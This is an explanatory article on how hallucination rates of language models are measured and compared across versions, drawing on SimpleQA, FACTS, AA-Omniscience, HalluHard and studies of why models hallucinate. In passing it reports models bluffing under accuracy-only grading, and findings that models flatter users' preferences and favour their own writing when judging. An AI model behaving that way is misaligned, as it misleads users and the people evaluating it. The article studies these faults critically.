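# Hallucination rates across language-model updates, and why grounding checks fall behind

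## What is a hallucination rate, and when has it regressed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of training text. Some of what it writes is false but reads just like what is true, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. To calculate a hallucination rate, a tester asks the model a set of questions, counts the hallucinations in its answers and divides by some total. Developers replace and adjust their models several times a year, so a rate describes only one version, and anyone who relies on a model will want to know whether the next version is better or worse. It is easy to get this comparison wrong, largely because different testers divide by different totals.

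### False statements and unsupported statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also note that hallucination is commonly defined instead as any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt.

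The two definitions cover different errors. Suppose a shop's handbook gives customers 30 days to return goods, but the shop has since cut the period to 14. A chatbot that is given the handbook and answers "30 days" has made a false statement that the handbook fully supports. If it answers "14 days" from memory, its statement is true but contradicts the handbook. A hallucination is therefore a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the documents it was given, and anyone reporting a figure needs to state which of the two it counts.

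Closed-book factuality is how accurate a model's answers are when it answers from memory, without documents or search. Groundedness is how well an answer is supported by the documents that the user supplied or the model cited. A grounding check automatically tests whether given documents support a model's claims.

A model can improve on one of these properties while getting worse on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models separately on both. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the closed-book questions correctly, up from 63.2% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the grounding test, which asks for long answers based on a given document, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 69.0%. Other models did much better on one test than on the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% closed-book and 36.2% on grounding, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%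 and 62.1%. Subtracting these accuracies from 100% does not give hallucination rates, because a closed-book response can miss the correct answer without being false if the model gives no answer.

### Declining to answer

An abstention is a response in which the model says it does not know or declines to give a specific answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used test that records abstentions separately. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. One asks on which American TV station a certain Canadian reality series made its debut. A judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. To make the test hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least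 one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so error rates on SimpleQA are a poor guide to how often models answer everyday questions falsely.

Whether a response counts as an error or an abstention depends on the grading rules. One SimpleQA example concerns a football match in which Wout Weghorst scored for the Netherlands. A response that names him but adds, tentatively, that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, since hedging does not excuse a contradiction. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a later test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes a grading example that leans the other way. There, a response that disclaims knowledge of who devised a thought experiment, then offers two possible names, counts as not attempted. Because a tentative guess can be graded either way, a published rate may include statements that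 the model made without much confidence, although the usual definitions cover confident falsehoods.

### Updates, snapshots and aliases

A model update is any change to what answers the user: new weights (the numbers that training has fixed inside the model), a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before each conversation), new retrieval of documents, new routing between models or new serving software. The definition is this wide because the hallucination rate can change even when the weights don't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety document released with the model, describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower "thinking" model for each question. OpenAI keeps training the router on user behaviour, and smaller "mini" models take over once someone reaches a usage limit. The same person could therefore encounter two different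 hallucination rates under the name GPT-5 in one afternoon. A silent update is one that users aren't told about.

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. Dated names allowed OpenAI to compare two snapshots, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, on the same SimpleQA measures in its addendum to the GPT-5 card on sensitive conversations. A product name can refer to two models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update, reports that paying ChatGPT subscribers got a new GPT-5.6 Sol while users of Codex, the company's coding product, stayed on the July version, so a hallucination rate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is ambiguous unless it comes with a month.

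To compare versions, a tester runs an evaluation suite on each one, that is, a set of test prompts, reference answers and scoring rules.

### What to divide by

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two small models on SimpleQA. o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The table below adds a larger and a smaller related model from the GPT-5 system card, counting every answer that was neither right nor wrong as an abstention, and divides the wrong answers by three totals. None of the models had web access.

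| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of attempted questions | Wrong, as share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

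Dividing false answers by all questions gives the chance that someone who asks a question of this kind gets a false answer, which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Dividing by attempted questions only gives the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one, which is 76% for o4-mini (75 of 99) and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 of 48). The newer model's advantage is much smaller on this second measure, because much of its lower rate across all questions comes from answering less often. Wei and colleagues report the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which is the complement of the second measure, as "correct given attempted".

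Non-correct responses include both false answers and abstentions. The last column gives the share of them that are false answers, dividing 75 by 76 and 26 by 78. Almost a quarter of o4-mini's answers were right, and its 99% means that when it did not give the right answer, it almost always gave a false one instead of abstaining.

For o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, all three calculations favour the newer model, though by different margins. That agreement is luck. For gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest of the family, the choice of denominator determines which model hallucinates less. The nano model has the lower error rate as a share of all questions (31% against 40%) and of non-correct responses (35% against 89%), but a much higher rate as a share of attempted questions (74% against 42%).

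Developers do not always define "hallucination rate" the same way, even within a document. The GPT-5 system card uses the term for the share of all SimpleQA questions that a model answers incorrectly. A few paragraphs earlier, it uses the same term for the percentage of factual claims in real ChatGPT conversations that contain an error.

### Counting claims

Claims are the natural unit for long answers, since a biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of them and get most right. But the number of claims per answer can change between versions. For example, a model's typical answer might make 10 claims, 2 of them false, before an update and 20 claims, 3 of them false, after it. The rate per claim has fallen from 20% to 15%, but each answer now contains three false claims instead of two.

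OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Compared with GPT-5.4, the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response. Both figures are improvements, but the claim-level figure alone would give readers a much rosier picture of what changed for users.

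Claim-level and response-level rates can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, o3 had a lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The o3 responses also contained more correct claims on average (7.7 against 6.8). These gaps are small and may be due to chance. The claim-level figure also includes minor errors, while the response-level figure counts only major ones, so a change in how serious the errors are could make the two rates diverge even if answers stayed the same length.

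### The AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis uses non-correct responses as its denominator, and since its figures circulate widely the definitions are worth having exactly. Jackson and colleagues sort each answer into one of four groups. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct ones (such as "25" where the reference is 24.8), *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. Then:

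- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, called the Omniscience Index in the 2025 paper, runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, an incorrect answer subtracts one, and an abstention doesn't change the total.

A model can have a high hallucination rate on this definition and still be right more often than not. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model must have answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 43% of questions it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of 86%,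 and the article gives 85.53% for the model at a slightly lower setting. The share of the model's answers that were false is less than half its hallucination rate.

Accuracy and hallucination rate can also rise together, because the hallucination rate's denominator excludes correct answers. For example, a model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and abstains on 30 has a hallucination rate of 30 out of 60, or 50%, and a net score of 10. If an updated version correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the old one abstained, and nothing else changes, accuracy rises to 60% and the net score rises to 30. The hallucination rate also rises, to 30 out of 40, or 75%, even though the number of false answers stays the same.

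A different update might make the model guess on all 30 questions where it used to abstain, getting 10 right and 20 wrong. Accuracy rises again, to 50%, and the hallucination rate reaches 100%. This time the user is worse off, with 20 more false answers, and the net score drops to 0. Accuracy and hallucination rate can therefore rise together whether the model has learned more or merely guesses where it used to abstain. The number of wrong answers across all questions distinguishes the two cases.

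The net score also depends on an arbitrary choice, the size of the penalty. Wei and colleagues had already proposed a score with an adjustable penalty. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and a right one earns 1, a guess raises the expected score when its probability of being right exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making, which is why Kalai and colleagues blame accuracy-only tests for encouraging bluffs. With the penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience, the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. On the SimpleQA figures above, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 to 22 with no penalty but loses by −51 to −4 with a penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues also concede that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

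### When a worse number is a regression

A new version of a model has regressed if it does worse than the old one on the same measure, with the same items and settings, by more than chance explains.

AA-Omniscience shows why hallucination rates need to be compared on the same questions. Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dates to October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models' net scores fell as a result, even though the models had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, and its judge is GPT-5.6 Luna instead of a Gemini 2.5 Flash preview.

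The settings include the judge, web access, the amount of reasoning and the wording of the prompt. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and models would probably abstain at a different rate without that sentence. Judges also make mistakes. When OpenAI had people re-examine the claims that its grader had assessed for the GPT-5 card, the people and the grader agreed on whether a claim was factual 75% of the time. The old version's figure needs checking for the same reasons. OpenAI notes that its comparison values for live models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the values published at launch.

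Some drops in a score may be due to chance. For its disallowed-content tests, the GPT-5 card separates statistically significant drops from those OpenAI attributes to "natural noise". Readers can make a similar distinction by eye in the FACTS results. Gemini's grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%, well outside the margins of about two points on each score. Its score on questions about images fell from 46.9% to 46.1%, which could easily be due to chance because the margins are 3.6 points.

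Anyone reporting a regression needs to name the use for which the measure matters. On this evidence, the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro looks like a regression for a law firm that has a model summarise contracts, but it was a large improvement for someone who asks general-knowledge questions that the model answers from memory. Between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, accuracy on SimpleQA fell by two points, which would count against the newer model in a quiz where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero. But the newer model also gave 49 fewer false answers per hundred questions. A pharmacist looking up doses would presumably accept the lower accuracy in return for that reduction, if a test on questions about doses showed the same pattern.

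## Have hallucination rates risen or fallen from version to version?

Hallucination rates have risen with some updates and fallen with others. In 2025 alone, one OpenAI release doubled the rate on a test about people, and a later one reduced the company's small models' wrong answers on SimpleQA by about two-thirds. Many of the figures in circulation come from different tests or settings, so they can't show whether a family of models is getting better.

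### The rise from o1 to o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares them with o1, an older model of the same type, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions on publicly available facts about people.

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
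| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

In the PersonQA results, only the increase from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3 is from one version to the next. The 48% rate is for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI expected to do worse because small models know less about the world. It would be more natural to compare o4-mini with o3-mini, which is missing from the table.

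Between o1 and o3, the hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled while accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, but that the cause needs more research. The figures fit this explanation. If both rates are shares of all questions, as in OpenAI's later SimpleQA results, then o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of the PersonQA questions, compared with only 8% for o3. Among the questions they did answer, o1 was wrong on about 25% and o3 on about 36%. So o3 was less reliable even when it answered, but the gap is smaller than the doubled rate suggests.

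On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate rose by seven points and accuracy rose by two. With more than 4,000 questions, chance would seldom move the difference between two models by more than about two points, so the seven-point rise also counts as a regression, though a much smaller one than on PersonQA. The card doesn't give the number of PersonQA questions, but a 17-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance even with 100.

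### OpenAI's later figures

The next generation gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA. The error rate fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a fair comparison because OpenAI published both figures together. Among the larger models, it fell from 51% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, but this comparison is looser because the first figure comes from o3's system card and the second from GPT-5's.

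o4-mini appears in both sets of results, so it offers a rough check on whether figures from the two documents are comparable. It answered 79% of questions wrong in April and 75% in the later comparison, while its accuracy went from 20% to 24%. Scores can therefore differ by about four points even when the model and test names stay the same. The 11-point fall from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is much larger, so the improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

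By GPT-5.5, OpenAI was also reporting errors in conversations that users had flagged, but only relative to GPT-5.4. Those relative improvements don't convert into a PersonQA score, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 has returned to o1's 16%.

### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), an academic test, allows a comparison of OpenAI versions that doesn't rely on the company's own measurements. The team wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for legal research. The research questions are based on abstracts of preprints posted up to 2023, half of them obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half famous (more than 1,000). The medical questions draw on published clinical guidelines. Because the team chose older material, the sources were probably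 in the models' training data.

A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, for three turns in all. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. A judge built on GPT-5-mini then picks out individual claims that have citations, searches the web, and opens the full text of the cited work where it can, including PDFs. The judge counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim.

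In the paper's own example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although they had to have answers that would not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper exists would have passed this claim.

In programming, the judge assesses each response as a whole and marks it as a hallucination if the code installs a package that doesn't exist, imports something that doesn't exist, or uses a function or argument that isn't in the library's documentation.

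The test measures groundedness, so a true statement attached to the wrong source counts against the model. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* therefore overstates the results by describing them as models producing incorrect information in nearly a third of cases even at best. The averages also mix units, combining the share of unsupported claims in three subjects with the share of faulty responses in programming.

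Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and its upgrade, GPT-5.2, each with reasoning ("thinking") switched off and on. The table gives the hallucination rates without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 52.8% | 46.4% | 46.9% | 33.5% |
| Research | 91.1% | 79.4% | 87.3% | 75.3% |
| Medicine | 92.8% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 74.0% |
| Programming | 50.3% | 36.8% | 41.2% | 32.2% |
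| Average | 71.8% | 58.8% | 64.8% | 53.8% |

GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5 in every subject, with thinking on or off. On average, the update cut the rate by 13 percentage points with thinking off and 11 with it on. The Decoder reports a drop from 71.8% to 53.8%, but that compares GPT-5 without thinking to GPT-5.2 with it. Five to seven of those 18 points come from turning on thinking, which GPT-5 users could already do.

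Some of the gaps are less certain than others. To save money, the team ran only 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and sampled up to five claims from each response. This gave up to 1,500 claims per subject, but claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so the six-point fall in law could shrink on a larger sample. The 20-point fall in medicine is much more certain.

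The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about 10 hours labelling just over 120 claims from 10 responses by hand. The judge agreed with them on whether the source existed for 97% of the claims, and on whether it supported the claim for 88%. (The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content labels.) Errors on that scale cast some doubt on the absolute rates, but they matter less for the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 if the judge errs about equally often on both.

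The study doesn't include successive versions from the other model families. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had hallucination rates of 79.5%, 65.6% and 60.0%, but Anthropic sells them side by side as models of different sizes. Google does the same with Gemini 3 Flash (69.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro (61.9%). Differences in size still matter when a provider moves users between models. GPT-5-mini had a rate of 75.9% and GPT-5-nano 85.1%, so switching someone from GPT-5 to GPT-5-nano would raise the hallucination rate by about as much as GPT-5.2 reduced it.

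#### Web search and nonexistent sources

Web search made a bigger difference than the new version did. It halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest in the study. The rate for GPT-5.2 with thinking fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search, GPT-5.2's rate in law rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and so did Opus's in programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately.

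| Model | Nonexistent or wrong reference | Content the source does not support | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

The two kinds of failure overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from all failures leaves the claims that cite a real work that doesn't support them. For Opus, that share fell from 45% to 23% once it could search. For GPT-5.2, it hardly changed, going from 47% to 46%, even though search eliminated most of the model's invented references.

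The researchers suspect that much of the difference between the two models comes from their choice of sources. GPT tended to find research papers, which are often available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could presumably read. If so, part of Claude's advantage comes from citing material that is easier to check, and a user who needs references to the original research might not get the full benefit.

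#### Longer reasoning and longer conversations

More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucinations. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings, though it cited 1,073 different sources at the highest and 734 at the lowest. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%). These differences complicate version comparisons, because a provider that moved GPT-5.2's default from low to medium would raise its rate on the legal questions by almost five points without changing the weights.

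In law, research and medicine, the rate also rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, and the researchers think the models were building on their own mistakes. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the user's requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. If an update improved first answers but made a model more likely to repeat its mistakes, a single-question test such as SimpleQA could show only the improvement.

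Since HalluHard doesn't reward abstention, the team added 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. Some were about papers and artworks the researchers had invented, and others were about real but obscure ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real. Thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain considerably more often but made DeepSeek abstain less often.

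### A test on which the older model leads

Newer OpenAI models don't hallucinate less than older ones on every test. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a reference world that the testers control. On its 12 hardest conditions, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate of any model, at 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 with thinking and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking.

The 1.6-point gap between o3 and GPT-5.5 is too small to call a regression, particularly as the results for individual conditions vary widely in both directions. In one condition o3 hallucinated 18.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 36.3%, while in another the figures were 26.2% and 17.5%. The selection of conditions also matters, because the list includes only those in which at least five models had a rate of 20% or more. Still, if the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 on HalluHard reflected a general decline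 in hallucination, one would expect GPT-5.5 to comfortably beat o3, which dates from April 2025.

### The leaders in November 2026

Current models differ widely on AA-Omniscience v1.1. These were the leaders in Artificial Analysis' rankings on 1 November 2026, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets. The Claude entries all use a configuration labelled "Default Fallback".

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
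|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate, as share of non-correct responses (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

No model leads on all three measures, and the most accurate one ranks far from the best on hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it was right on about 59% of questions, wrong on about 5%, and either abstained or was partly right on the remaining 37%. Fable answers more questions correctly than Gemini but also gives nearly five times as many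 wrong answers.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It isn't among the top three on net score, and its low error rate would have put it there if it had answered half correctly. Fewer correct answers in exchange for fewer errors may be an excellent tradeoff for a user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer.

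A ranking on a single date doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini improved with its last update, and scores from the original AA-Omniscience can't supply the missing comparison.

### Invented references

Fabricated citations were among the first hallucinations to attract wide attention. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, searched for every work it cited, and found that 55% did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models rarely invented citations, although some still did.

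This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, retested. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured the strength of the effect in each model, fitted a trend line by release date, and used it to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

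The faults that got worse were models' preference for their own writing when they act as judges, their habit of praising whatever the user prefers, and the unevenness of their supposedly random numbers. Hallucination has improved unevenly. Fabricated citations have disappeared, but invented software package names and hallucinations in niche subjects have only weakened. HalluHard tests for both, which may partly explain why its hallucination rates remain so high.

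Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings either no longer held or had shrunk substantially. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of coverage in the journal *Nature*, puts the average life of the findings that mostly disappeared at about 16 months. Lifetimes varied widely. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers first reported the problem, but they kept describing Black women as resilient for more than three years.

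The study is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, and its definition of "expired" is fairly lenient. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, a fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so the finding would count as expired even if a model still invented about one reference in nine. The best models seem to do far better than that. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the post, interprets its results as showing that the most advanced models are at or close to zero, and adds that any rate above zero is too high. The study covers widely cited failures, which developers have more reason to fix than obscure ones, so its results may make faults appear to fade faster than they generally do.

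How often models invent references also depends on the request. On HalluHard's research questions, 38.6% of the claims Opus 4.5 made without search came with a nonexistent or wrong reference. Opus 4.5 is older than the models Queen and Zou single out, and HalluHard asks for a citation for every factual claim, half the time on a subject drawn from a little-known paper. A short literature review lets the model choose works it knows. "Almost no invented references" therefore fairly describes recent models on the 2023 prompts, but it would be rash to extend it to every request for sources.

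Meanwhile, fake references in published papers have become more common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. These were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career authors, and journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. In a separate audit, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found more than 4,000 fake references in nearly 3,000 biomedical papers, and a 12-fold increase over three years (CBS News, *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*).

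Unlike the Stanford study, the audits count the invented citations that reach print. That number depends on how many authors use a language model, which model they use and whether they check its output. If a model's rate of invented citations fell from 50% to 1% while authors took a hundred times as many citations from it, twice as many fakes would reach their manuscripts. According to UA.News, Topaz says the probable cause is wider use, and notes that some of the models people use are not the newest.

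Research on the models themselves also lags. Turner cites an April 2026 study that tested ChatGPT on life-science exams using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A hallucination rate in a new paper can easily describe a model that most readers have stopped using.

### Where versions can be compared

On measures that allow a fair comparison, the clearest improvements are that gpt-5-thinking-mini gives fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and that GPT-5.2 grounds its cited claims better than GPT-5. Closed-book accuracy on FACTS rose by 13 points from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Invented references in literature reviews have also become rare, though this is a trend across many developers' models.

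o3 hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA and SimpleQA, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower than its predecessor on the FACTS grounding test. But both newer models answered more questions correctly from memory.

These tests don't provide comparable rates across Anthropic's models. Opus 4.5's rate was 60.0% on HalluHard and Opus 4.6's was 19.5% on HalluWorld, both without thinking or search, but the two tests have too little in common for the drop to show an improvement. OpenAI's figures compare o1 with o3, o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, but they use measures that can't be combined, so the total change since o1 is unknown.

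## Why can a more capable model make more false claims?

A model can know more than its predecessor and still make more false claims, because the number of errors also depends on how often it answers when it is unsure. In experiments, some common training methods made small open models abstain less or lose facts they used to recall. It is much harder to tell which of these happened in a commercial model such as o3, because OpenAI publishes little about o3's training.

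### Errors from pretraining

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, answer questions and avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, pretraining produces errors even if every document is true.

Their proof links writing to the simpler task of labelling statements as valid or invalid. A pretrained model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can be used as a labeller. Let *E* be the number of plausible false statements. The labeller accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E* and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test statements come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are false statements picked at random.

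Both of the labeller's possible mistakes correspond to errors in writing. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid statements, the model considers them unlikely. A well-calibrated model still gives unlikely statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, but when false statements far outnumber valid ones, most of that probability goes to false ones. Adding up the two effects gives

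error rate ≥ 2 × (labelling error rate) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text they make up.

Suppose the model has to state the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in training. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the labeller rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the labeller's error rate is 50%. The formula then gives the model an error rate of at least 100% − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

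A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. Pretraining also tends to keep *δ* small, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in well-calibrated pretrained models. For example, a system that answered questions from a fixed database and said "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate.

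*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) estimates how many facts a model will be missing by counting those that appear exactly once in the training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts corrections, which come to about one percentage point plus *δ* for birthdays and a billion training examples. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

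Other errors happen because the model is bad at a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. Better reasoning can't supply a missing fact, though, such as a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data.

Models also make mistakes about facts they know. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described pairs of similar scientists and added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to pick between the two names. Models made many of the errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The researchers think that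 familiar associations crowd out the decisive detail, as when a model advises someone to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away, overlooking that the car has to be there.

In a talk about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The paper explains well why pretrained models hallucinate about rare facts, but it doesn't imply that a newer model will hallucinate more often. Explaining a rise between versions requires looking at what developers do after pretraining.

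### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for "I don't know", but its rubric may still rank that response below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that is 60% sure of an answer earns 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Like Wei and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues propose an adjustable penalty for wrong answers, but they would state it in the prompt. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

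*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) The model that is 60% sure now expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from a guess, so it does better by abstaining.

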